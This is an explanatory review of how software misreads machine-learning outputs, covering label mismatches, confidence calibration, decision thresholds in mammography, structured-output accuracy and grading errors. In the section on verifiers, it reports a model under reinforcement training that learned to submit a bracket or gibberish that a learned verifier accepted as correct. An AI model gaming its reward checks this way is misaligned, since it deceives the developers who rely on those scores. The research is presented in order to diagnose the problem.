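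Wan and colleagues tested Keeper on 63 Python programs whose behaviour depends on a model's output, giving each program 100 inputs. Keeper reached about 91% of the branches on average. Randomly chosen real images, texts and recordings reached about 75% of the branches in programs that use vision models and 54% in those that use speech models. Keeper exposed 35 failures in 25 of the programs: 24 accuracy failures, 8 crashes and 3 pieces of dead code. It also raised two false alarms.

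Hand inspection and Keeper found largely different faults. The 2021 audit had covered 45 of the 63 programs. In those 45, Keeper exposed 32 failures, and the audit had identified only 3 of them. The two methods had different aims, but the small overlap suggests that either one alone undercounts the faults.

The journal version, *Keeper* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covers 104 programs. Average branch coverage was about 95%, and the tool exposed 74 failures in 45 programs. It also detected 19 cases of needlessly slow code, which brought the number of programs with some kind of problem to 56. Of the 51 accuracy failures, the researchers traced 33 to the programs' choice of labels or cut-offs and 18 to limitations of the service.

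The count of 18 probably overstates how often the models are at fault. One of the 18, a clothing program, looked for the label "person", which the image-classification service never returns. Replacing it with "human" raised the share of correct results only to 45%, because the service tends to describe pictures of people by their clothes and hairstyles. If the developer had called the object-detection service instead, the share would have been 100%. Keeper changes how a program reads an output but does not try a different service, so a poor choice of service can look like a weak model in its results.

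### How far to trust the test

Keeper's verdicts depend on Bing. If Bing returns a photo for "fire" and Phoenix doesn't report a fire, Keeper counts a missed fire, even though nobody has looked at the photo. The researchers defend this by arguing that hundreds of millions of people use search engines and are satisfied with the top results. They accept that the results can still be wrong, which is one reason they set the threshold at 75% rather than 100%.

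A more serious problem is that correct search results may not resemble the program's real inputs. A search for "paper" returned mostly notebook pages, which would be a poor test for a program that sorts coloured paper. A property-management program looked for the label "wall" in photos of rooms, but the search returned brick walls, which the service mostly labelled as bricks. The 2022 version of Keeper misreported such failures as dead code. For the journal version, the researchers also searched for related phrases the search engine suggested, such as "office wall". With more varied photos, Keeper found 8 more accuracy failures and could repair 5 of them.

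The photos that should not trigger a branch are even less realistic. When a branch requires only that certain labels be absent, Keeper uses blank pictures and images from a random-image generator. Keeper presumably tested Phoenix for false alarms this way, so the absence of false alarms from the repaired program is weak evidence that it would not raise one for a sunset or a lit candle.

Keeper largely cannot test reliance. One of its false alarms concerned a branch that runs only when the service returns a particular label with low confidence, and Keeper has no good way to find photos that produce low-confidence answers. Its threshold is also fixed regardless of how serious a failure would be, so a fire alarm has to meet the same standard as a photo album.

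Surveys give the verdicts some independent support. For the 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues showed 100 online participants the results of four programs before and after Keeper's changes, without saying which was which. More participants preferred the changed version of each program, but between 20% and 26% preferred the original. The journal version reports that about 78% of users considered the changed programs at least as good as the originals. This is weaker evidence than a preference for the changes because it includes users who saw no difference.

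### Repairing the program or the model

Keeper suggests repairs to the program's code. For image labels these are easy to judge, since a developer can see that "flame" belongs with "fire". For sentiment scores, Keeper fits a formula to the labelled tweets using logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups by a weighted sum. One program in the journal version recorded that a user liked something whenever the score was above 0 and no higher than 0.5. Keeper's repair keeps that reading only if

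3.0 × score − 0.3 × magnitude ≥ 0,

and otherwise classes the text as neutral. In other words, the magnitude must be no more than ten times the score. A text with a score of 0.2 is positive if its magnitude is 1 and neutral if its magnitude is 3.

This formula uses both numbers, as Google advises, but it uses the magnitude in the opposite way. Under Google's rule a text is neutral when its magnitude is very low, whereas under Keeper's it is neutral when the magnitude is high for its score. Each rule makes some sense, because a text can be neutral if it expresses little emotion or if its praise and complaints roughly cancel out. But a text with a score of 0.2 and a magnitude of 3 is positive under Google's rule and neutral under Keeper's. A checker that only tests whether a program uses both numbers would accept either rule. To choose between them, a developer would need texts from the program's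 own users, with human judgements of what they express.

SmartGear, a tool from 2023, converts mismatched outputs at run time as they pass from the model to the program, without changing either. For Phoenix, such an adapter could send the program "fire" when the service returned "flame". The adapter needs its own list of which labels are equivalent for the program, and an error in that list would cause a new misreading.

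ChameleonAPI, developed by Liu and colleagues, changes the model to suit the program. It relies on many model errors being harmless. A later version of the waste sorter sends clothes to a "donate" category. If the service labels a shirt "jacket", the program still makes the right decision, but if the service labels it "paper", the shirt goes into recycling. The order of the labels can also matter because the program acts on the first one it recognises, so "shirt, paper" leads to donation and "paper, shirt" to recycling.

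Liu and colleagues studied how 77 programs turn AI outputs into decisions. No program used more than 54 of the image classifier's nearly 20,000 labels to make a decision. The programs usually grouped several labels as equivalent, with an average of 4.7 labels per group. Most pairs of programs (88%) had no labels in common. A provider that trains one model for all of them therefore spends much of its effort on distinctions that any given program ignores.

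ChameleonAPI analyses the program's code to find its groups of labels and the order in which it checks them. It then builds a loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) that penalises only mistakes that would change the program's decision. It retrains the model with that loss function and serves the new version through the same interface, so the developer doesn't have to change any code. Retraining took up to 24 minutes on a single graphics card. In tests on 57 programs, the customised models led to 43% fewer wrong decisions than the best commercial service tested.

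That result concerns model errors more than misreadings. Liu and colleagues define the correct decision as the one the program would make if given the labels people assigned to the picture. Suppose people label a photo "flame" and the program checks only for "fire". By this definition, the program is correct to report no fire, and retraining isn't meant to change that. ChameleonAPI fits the model better to the program's existing rules, including any mistakes in them.

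Retraining also requires access to a model and suitable training data, which customers of a closed service don't have, so in practice the provider would have to offer it. It also tailors the output to one application. Once training stops penalising confusion between "shirt" and "jacket", those labels no longer reliably distinguish the two. Sculley and colleagues warn that other programs can start using a model's outputs without the provider's knowledge, and such a program may wrongly rely on the distinction.

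## When can a program treat a confidence score as a probability?

Suppose the developer of Phoenix changed it to use the confidence scores it now discards. If missing a fire is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, Phoenix should sound the alarm whenever the probability of a fire is above 1%. Applying that cut-off to the "fire" score would work only if the scores matched how often photos actually show a fire, so that, for example, about 2% of photos with a score of 2% showed one. Whether they match depends on the model and on the photos people send it, and the developer can't tell from the score alone.

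### Where the score comes from

A typical classifier first computes a raw number for each label, called a logit. Logits can be negative or very large, so a final step, the softmax function, converts them into scores:

score of label k = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)],

where zₖ is the logit of label k and K is the number of labels. The exponentials make every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "fire", "sunset" and "lamp" give scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the labels in the same order but raises the score for "fire" to 0.87. Any three numbers would come out of this formula looking like probabilities, because no step compares them with how often the label is right.

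Training only loosely ties a network's confidence scores to how often its predictions are correct. It usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the score of the correct label falls. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain that once a network labels almost all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by pushing the scores closer to 1. The network's confidence on new examples then rises more than its accuracy.

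### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(the label is correct, given a score of p) = p.

Few outputs share exactly the same score, so testers usually group them into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|,

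where nₘ of the n outputs fall in bin m. The table works this out for 1,000 hypothetical outputs in three bins.

| Scores in the bin | Outputs | Average score | Share correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 |

The ECE is 0.075. This figure depends on the choice of bins, because scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low in the same bin. A low ECE also doesn't make a score useful. If a model gave every output the same score, equal to its overall accuracy, its ECE would be zero, but a program couldn't use that score to tell correct labels from incorrect ones. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) distinguishes calibration from informativeness for this reason.

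### The threshold for acting

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and p the probability that the event is real. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. A program should act when

(1 − p) × F ≤ p × M, which means p ≥ F / (F + M).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. The threshold can also differ from case to case. In one example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

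Suppose a needless stop by a car's automatic brake does 1 unit of harm and hitting an obstacle does 99. The ratio is the same as for the fire alarm, so the threshold for braking is again 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. The detector gives a stretch of road an obstacle score of 0.005, so the car does not brake. If the score were a true probability, this would be the right choice, because the expected harm would be 0.005 × 99 = 0.495 without braking and 0.995 with braking.

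If obstacles are present in 3% of the cases with this score, not braking has an expected loss of 0.03 × 99 = 2.97, and braking has one of 0.97 × 1 = 0.97. The car wrongly chooses not to brake because it misreads the score as a probability. A developer who had measured the true frequency could correct this without changing the detector, by having the program treat a score of 0.005 as a probability of 0.03.

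The score in this example is wrong by only 0.025, which would hardly affect the ECE. A much larger error could be harmless. If the detector gave a score of 0.5 where the true frequency was 0.9, the car would brake at either value.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues drew attention to the problem by comparing an older, five-layer image network with a 110-layer one. On a set of small photos in 100 classes, the older network's average score was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its scores were much too high, with an ECE of 16.53%. To correct such scores, the researchers proposed temperature scaling:

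1. Set aside labelled examples that the model did not see in training.
2. Run the model on them and record the logits.
3. Divide all the logits by the same positive number T, apply softmax, and find the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood.
4. Use that T for all later outputs.

Dividing logits of 4, 2 and 0 by a temperature of T = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the top score from 0.87 to 0.67. The labels stay in the same order, so the accuracy does not change. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 1.26%.

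A customer of a closed service can do this too if the service returns a softmax score for every label. The logarithms of those scores differ from the logits only by a constant, which softmax cancels out. If the service returns only the top label's score, the customer can use histogram binning, which replaces each score with the share of correct labels in its bin. On the same network, this reduced the ECE to 2.66%. Both methods require labelled examples, and Guo and colleagues assume that later inputs come from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which both calibration and accuracy got worse when the data changed.

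### Confidence scores from language models

A language model applies softmax to choose each next token, a word or part of a word. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, is often fairly well calibrated. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, using example answers and rewards for preferred ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares models before and after post-training on 22,267 factual queries. ECE rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The base models rarely gave a wrong answer with high confidence, whereas the post-trained ones assigned probabilities of at least 0.95 to invented answers.

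One likely cause is the way developers score models. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy.

Post-training does not always damage calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of further training one small model on the same data. Training on example answers restored calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, made the model more accurate but did not correct its miscalibration. However, in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), reinforcement learning did improve calibration when the reward was based on the model's own token-level confidence. Calibration therefore seems to depend more on what the training rewards than on whether it uses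 reinforcement learning.

Many commercial services do not return token probabilities, so a program has to ask the model for a confidence score. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in this way. Each model answered 200 private multiple-choice questions three times, returning an answer and a probability in JSON, which programs can parse. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

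The study scored 15 models with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. A program that ignored Flash-Lite's stated confidence and assumed 50% for every answer would have scored 0.25.

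A model can get a good Brier score without being well calibrated, because the score also rewards accuracy. A model that was right 85% of the time and always claimed certainty would score 0.15, which is better than the random baseline, but a program could learn nothing from its stated confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but that model and the best-calibrated one have the same Brier score to three decimal places. The evidence that some models state badly misleading confidence is much stronger.

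The confidence that small models state can be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models do encode a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy internally, but that this estimate is almost unrelated to the internal signal for stated confidence. The paper's method aligns the two by altering the model's internal activity, which a customer of a closed service cannot do.

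A developer can still treat the stated number as a raw score and measure how often answers with that number are right. But if nearly every answer comes with the same number, recalibration cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Calibration for a particular decision

Even if a model's scores for its top label are calibrated, they can mislead a program that needs the probability of another label. Suppose a skin-image model gives "harmless mole" 90%, "melanoma" 2% and "other harmless condition" 8%. Among patients with this prediction, 90% do have a harmless mole, as the top score indicates, but 8% have melanoma and 2% have the other condition. A clinic program that refers patients when the probability of melanoma exceeds 5% would use the model's 2% score and send all of these patients home.

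Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) show in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* which decisions each kind of calibration supports. Calibration of the top label is enough for a program that either accepts the label or abstains, if every wrong label is equally harmful. To support every possible decision, the whole set of predicted probabilities must match the true frequencies. Checking this can take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of labels.

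Their alternative, decision calibration, covers only a chosen class of losses and decision rules. A loss ℓ gives the cost of each action for each outcome, and a decision rule δ turns a prediction p̂ into an action. A model is decision calibrated if, for every loss and rule in the class,

average of ℓ(ŷ, δ(p̂)) = average of ℓ(y, δ(p̂)),

where ŷ is an outcome drawn at random from the model's prediction and y is the true outcome. In other words, the loss computed from the predictions equals the loss the program actually incurs. The braking example violates this condition, because the computed loss is 0.495 and the actual loss is 2.97.

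Decision calibration gives a program two guarantees. First, its developer can calculate its average loss before learning any true outcomes. Second, the program does best by taking the predictions at face value. The rule that does so has the lowest computed loss, and computed and actual losses are equal for every rule in the class, so no other rule in the class can have a lower actual loss.

Both guarantees concern averages over a population, and Zhao and colleagues warn against applying them to individual patients. The guarantees also cover only rules that depend on the prediction alone. They would not cover a brake that also took darkness into account, and its detector could be decision calibrated over all journeys but badly wrong at night.

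A tester can check decision calibration without seeing inside the model, using a set of its predictions and the true outcomes. For a given decision rule, the tester groups the cases by the action the rule would take and compares each group's average prediction with its actual outcomes. The tester then searches for the rule with the largest total gap between the two, and the model passes if that gap is within a chosen tolerance. Zhao and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of possible actions, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of labels. For a brake with one obstacle score, the tester only has to search over thresholds.

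Checking only the threshold the program already uses could miss an error. Suppose a tenth of the cases that score below 0.01 score 0.005 and contain obstacles 3% of the time, while the rest score 0.004 and contain them 0.12% of the time. The average score and the overall obstacle rate are both about 0.41%, so the group looks calibrated. Checking at a threshold of 0.0045 would reveal the error because it separates the two kinds of case.

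When a model fails, the same method can correct it by adjusting the predictions in the worst groups and repeating the search. Zhao and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorts skin images into seven conditions with about 90% accuracy. Before the correction, a hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment would generally have had a much higher loss than the predictions implied. Afterwards, the actual and predicted losses nearly matched. Across 500 random loss functions in a wider test, the actual loss fell only slightly, so the main benefit was knowing the loss in advance.

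### What later theory adds

The worst rule is hard to find. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that checking decision calibration can be computationally inefficient, even with enough examples. Zhao and colleagues used an approximate search, so a model might pass because the search missed its worst rule.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, extend decision calibration to losses that do not grow in proportion to the outcome, such as those of an investor who especially fears large losses. They prove that if a program always picks the best-looking action, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the loss functions become more complex. The problem disappears if the program instead chooses at random, with better-looking actions more likely. Random choice may suit a model of human decisions,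 but an engineer might reject a brake that responded differently to the same score.

Another approach is to measure how much a program's decisions could improve if it adjusted the scores first. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that if any adjustment is allowed, no finite number of examples is enough to estimate the largest possible improvement. The same is true of the ECE when scores can take any value, because a tester may see each exact score only once. According to *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025), the ECE is testable only for models whose scores take discrete values. A service that rounded its scores to a few levels would therefore be easier to check.

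The saving can be measured if adjustments have to keep the scores in order, so that a higher score never maps to a lower probability than a lower score. Gopalan and colleagues cite a bound for this case. For each range of scores, a tester multiplies the share of cases in that range by the gap between their average score and the true frequency. The saving is at most twice the largest of these products. Suppose 2% of road scenes score 0.005, 3% of those contain obstacles, and the other scores are accurate. The largest product is 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.0005, and twice that is 0.001. The bound assumes that the loss from an action varies by at most 1 between outcomes, so the brake's developer has to multiply by 99, which gives a limit of 0.099 per scene. The actual saving is 0.02 × (2.97 − 0.97) = 0.04. A seemingly tiny calibration error can therefore matter a great deal when a miss causes a very large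 loss.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

A threshold can fail in a new place even if the model and the consequences of errors stay the same, because the event becomes more or less common. Elkan gives a formula for updating a probability when only the base rate changes. It multiplies the old odds, p / (1 − p), by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old base-rate odds. Suppose the braking detector was calibrated on roads where 1% of scenes contained an obstacle, and the car moves to a city where 6% do. A score of 0.005 now corresponds to a probability of about 0.031, so a car using the original threshold fails to brake when it should.

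The formula assumes that obstacles and clear roads look the same in both places. In breast screening, differences between X-ray machines can break that assumption. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial algorithm on 22,673 mammograms taken with three devices in a Swiss screening programme. The algorithm gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100, which is not a probability of cancer. They simulated a system that flagged every mammogram scoring at or above a threshold, first with one threshold for all the devices and then with the best threshold for each.

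| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Cancers caught at 23 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Best threshold for the device | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at the device's own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Cancers caught at that threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |

The shared threshold missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips device. Radiologists had found slightly more cancers per thousand women on that device than on the others, so a lower rate of disease does not explain the low scores. Blum and colleagues suspect that the algorithm's training included too few Philips images. A separate threshold for the device still missed 8 cancers, because changing a threshold cannot improve how well the scores separate cancers from healthy cases.

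With so few cancers, the detection rates are imprecise, and the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which probably makes the device-specific results look better than they are. The evidence that scores differ between devices is much stronger, with a median of 3 on the Philips device, 8 on GE and 10 on Siemens. The researchers chose thresholds that maximised the sum of the share of cancers flagged and the share of healthy cases left unflagged. With 130 cancers among 22,673 mammograms, this treats a missed cancer as about 173 times as bad as a false alarm, and a screening programme might have chosen a different ratio.

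A threshold can also fail when the ranking is still good. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set thresholds for Google's mammography system using British data from 2016. When they ran it at two screening services in 2023, without letting it affect patients' care, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, well above the target. Its AUC, which measures only ranking, was still 0.98. After about two weeks, they raised the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A new version of a model can also shift the scores, even with the same patients and machines.

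Kelly and colleagues noticed the problem mainly from the share of women flagged, which a program can monitor without waiting for diagnoses. But that share would also rise if more women had cancer, so a tester needs the true outcomes to know whether the threshold is wrong.

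## How well do ordinary programs read what language models write?

An image classifier chooses its labels from a fixed list, and its confidence score is always a number. A language model writes text, so it can give the same answer in many forms. The program that receives the text usually extracts the answer using fixed rules that work only for the forms its developer expected.

Suppose a garage's booking program asks a language model to read a mechanic's note and report how long a repair will take. The program asks for JSON, a text format that gives each value a name, and the model writes:

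`{"duration": 180, "unit": "minutes"}`

The program extracts the number after "duration" and reserves the workshop for that many minutes. Each step can fail. When generating the answer, the model may misunderstand the note and write 80, which is a model error. It may also put a sentence before the record, so that extraction fails and the program makes no booking. Or it may write:

`{"duration": 3, "unit": "hours"}`

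This record is just as correct, and the program extracts the number without difficulty. But it then ignores the unit and reserves the workshop for three minutes. The Mars Climate Orbiter's case was different because its thruster figures were themselves in the wrong unit.

### Constrained decoding

Developers can prevent stray text with constrained decoding, which restricts what the model can write. The developer supplies a grammar or a schema, which states what fields a record must have and what type of value goes in each. Before the model chooses each token, the decoder rules out those that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

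new probability of a permitted token = old probability / Z,

where Z is the total probability of all the permitted tokens.

Suppose the model has written `{"duration": `. It gives 60% to a quotation mark, which would begin the text "three hours", 30% to 180 and 10% to 3. If the schema requires a number, the quotation mark is excluded and the remaining probability, Z, is 0.4. Dividing by Z raises 180 to 75% and 3 to 25%. Both lead to a valid record. But if the schema also allows only "minutes" as the unit, an output of 3 means that the repair takes three minutes. The constraint then produces a model error, when the model would otherwise have given a correct answer in hours.

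Because Z is never more than 1, rescaling can't lower the probability of a permitted answer. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that constraining the final answer does not reduce accuracy, as long as the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the constraint permits the correct answer. The proof counts any answer that doesn't fit the required format as wrong, whatever it means, so ruling out "three hours" doesn't reduce measured accuracy, even though that answer was right.

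### Valid records with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured format and content separately. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the resulting record with a reference answer. GPT-5.4 scored best overall. Its records fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values matched the reference, and only 46.9% of the records matched it completely. In one example, a record lists "American country music artist" as an occupation when the source supports only "country music artist", and a schema that asks for text accepts either.

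These figures overstate how often the content was wrong, because the main measure requires an exact match. A model that wrote "United States" where the reference had "American" scored zero for that value, as did a model that listed correct values in a different order. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9%. But some mismatches would still matter in practice. A program that checks whether a nationality is "American" would misread "United States", much as Phoenix misread "flame".

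The models also ran with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Results depended heavily on the source. The best accuracy for values was 83.0% on encyclopedia passages but 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The researchers work for the company JigsawStack, which appears to have a model in the ranking.

The same gap appears in tool calls, which are structured outputs that call a program with named arguments, for example to search a database. *Agent Seer* (2026), which generates test scenarios for tools, sorted 360 records with faulty arguments by their worst fault. The worst fault was an inaccurate value in 223 of them (62%). A schema could have caught at most the 93 records (26%) whose worst fault was a wrong format, type or argument name, or a missing argument.

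Language models still make format errors. Most of the models in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) consistently produced wrong types as well as wrong values. *LLMStructBench* (2026), which tests data extraction from everyday emails, found that changing the prompting method shifted errors between invalid structure and wrong values. A developer who checks only whether the JSON is valid could therefore mistake a shift toward wrong values for an improvement.

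### Do format requirements make answers worse?

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which reported that strict formats can hurt performance on reasoning tasks but help with classification. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it. They gave six open-weight models science, maths and logic questions and asked for answers in JSON or one of three other formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered accuracy further, from 57.3% to 55.7%, but raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

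*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. On 200 school maths problems, asking for JSON barely lowered scores, but enforcing a grammar lowered them by 1.2 points for one model, 4.4 for another and 25.3 for a third. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when both used the same prompt and expected format. They attribute earlier reports of harm mainly to comparisons between different prompts.

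The tests used different models and software, so the loss of accuracy probably has to be measured for each combination. Researchers agree more on a remedy, which is to let the model reason in ordinary text before it fills in the record. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened significantly in 2. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard maths problems dropped to 10% when it had to answer through a function call and wrote only the arguments, with no visible reasoning.

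A constrained model can also return a valid record that contains no answer. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML, another text format, on GPT-5.4-nano, its maths accuracy fell by 59 points. The model had filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." A program that checked only the format would have accepted these responses.

The grading program can also distort these comparisons by misreading answers. Lee and colleagues first scored the maths answers with fixed rules, which missed correct answers in unfamiliar markup and so overstated how much formatting hurt performance. They then switched to a language model as the grader. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) compared several methods on identical reasoning, so any difference in scores came from how each method extracted the answer.

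### Graders that extract the wrong answer

Automatic graders provide the best measurements of misreading, because the correct answer to each question is known. Many graders find the model's answer with a regular expression, a text pattern that may, for example, pick out whatever follows "The answer is". The grader then compares the extracted text with the correct answer.

*xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested three widely used grading frameworks on 4,482 responses from eight models. People had marked the final answer in each response. The table shows how often each framework extracted that answer and how often it graded the response correctly. The last column gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a set of school maths problems under each framework's extraction rules.

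| Framework | Correct extraction | Correct verdict | Llama's maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass | 74.4% | 88.7% | 77.0% |
| LM Eval Harness | 67.8% | 85.9% | 80.3% |
| UltraEval | 39.8% | 70.0% | 2.2% |

The verdicts were right more often than the extractions, probably because a grader that extracts the wrong text from a wrong answer still marks the answer wrong. The first two columns are only roughly comparable across frameworks, because OpenCompass and UltraEval handled two of the four question types and LM Eval Harness handled all four.

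Yu and colleagues also trained small language models to extract answers. The smallest, with 500 million parameters, extracted the answer correctly from 93.4% of the responses. OpenCompass and LM Eval Harness, which use fixed rules, were each correct for about 80% of another set of responses, where some prompts specified how to state the final answer. This suggests that clear instructions help fixed rules work better but don't make them reliable, although the tasks also differed between the two sets.

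### When misreadings shape training

When developers use a grader's verdicts to train a model, the grader's mistakes also affect what the model learns. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times and a program called a verifier compares each final answer with the reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

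Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based verifiers on model answers to problems from four maths datasets. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct, and its judgements agreed closely with those of human annotators. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct. But the verifiers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. They tended to reject more correct answers from stronger models. The researchers give "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as an example of equivalent answers that such rules can fail to match.

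In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models independently re-examine about 226,000 answers that another rule-based verifier had marked wrong. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. The share of all correct answers that the verifier rejected must be smaller. The researchers had generated four responses to each of about 250,000 problems. If the verifier correctly accepted nearly all the remaining responses, it rejected about 10% of correct answers. That figure would be higher if many of the remaining responses had no answer in the required format.

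The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as when one used an interval and the other used an inequality.

The training method that both groups used explains why these rejections matter. It compares the attempts at a problem with one another by giving each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

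Suppose two of eight attempts at a problem are correct. If the verifier rejects both, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. If it rejects only one, the accepted attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven have about −0.4. Training then discourages the rejected correct answer as strongly as the six wrong ones. The model therefore learns both to solve the problem and to write its answer in a form the verifier can read.

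In training runs by Xu and colleagues, the rule-based verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of all attempts. Early in one comparison, it found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems, whereas the language models found none for 35%. The researchers trained TinyV, a small language model, to recheck the answers the rules reject. With TinyV, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.7% on a set of problems with hard-to-verify answers, compared with 58.6% under the rules alone. Its scores on three other benchmarks changed by little more than a point either way, but a rule-based verifier graded those benchmarks, so these scores may understate the benefit. The gain on the hard-to-verify set is probably larger than usual because the training problems were ones on which false rejections had occurred.

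Huang and colleagues tried a similar combination, in which a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected. The model trained this way averaged 57.3 over six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for training with the rules alone. They also tried a second verifier, specially trained to recognise correct answers, which did better in advance tests but worse in use. After about 450 training steps, the model under training had learned to submit a single bracket or a string of gibberish, which this verifier accepted as a correct answer. The best average score with this verifier was 55.6. Replacing fixed rules with a language model can therefore reduce false rejections while creating false acceptances, which the rules had almost entirely avoided.

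### Faults in ordinary applications

Most applications have no reference answers, so researchers have to look for misreadings in code and bug reports. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, examined 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a searchable store of documents. They confirmed 320 defect reports, sorted them by cause and searched all the applications for similar faults. They found 546 defects of 18 types, and 77% of the applications had more than three types.

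Most of the fault types do not involve reading the model's output. The most common ones included prompts that exceeded the model's length limit (85% of applications) and missing checks on the input's format (83%). Two types concern the output directly. In 26% of applications, the model could return a format that the next step couldn't use, and in 36% it returned unnecessary text. Like the earlier audits, this one doesn't show how often a fault causes a failure.

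The finance module of h2oGPT, a document-processing application, expects JSON, but the model sometimes wrote a tuple (a list in round brackets), which the program could not decode. At other times the JSON was valid but lacked a dollar sign or had a timestamp in the wrong format. Constrained decoding would prevent the tuple, and a sufficiently detailed schema could enforce the timestamp's format, but neither would ensure that the price was right.

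Another application, DB-GPT, turns users' questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. Of the queries it wrote for 1,534 test questions, 24% had syntax errors. Simple rules, or asking the model again with the error message included, could have fixed about 27% of these, but the application showed the user only a general error. A database rejects a query with a syntax error, but it will run a valid query that answers the wrong question. Running a model's output unchecked is also a security risk, because anyone who can influence that output may be able to make the program execute harmful commands.

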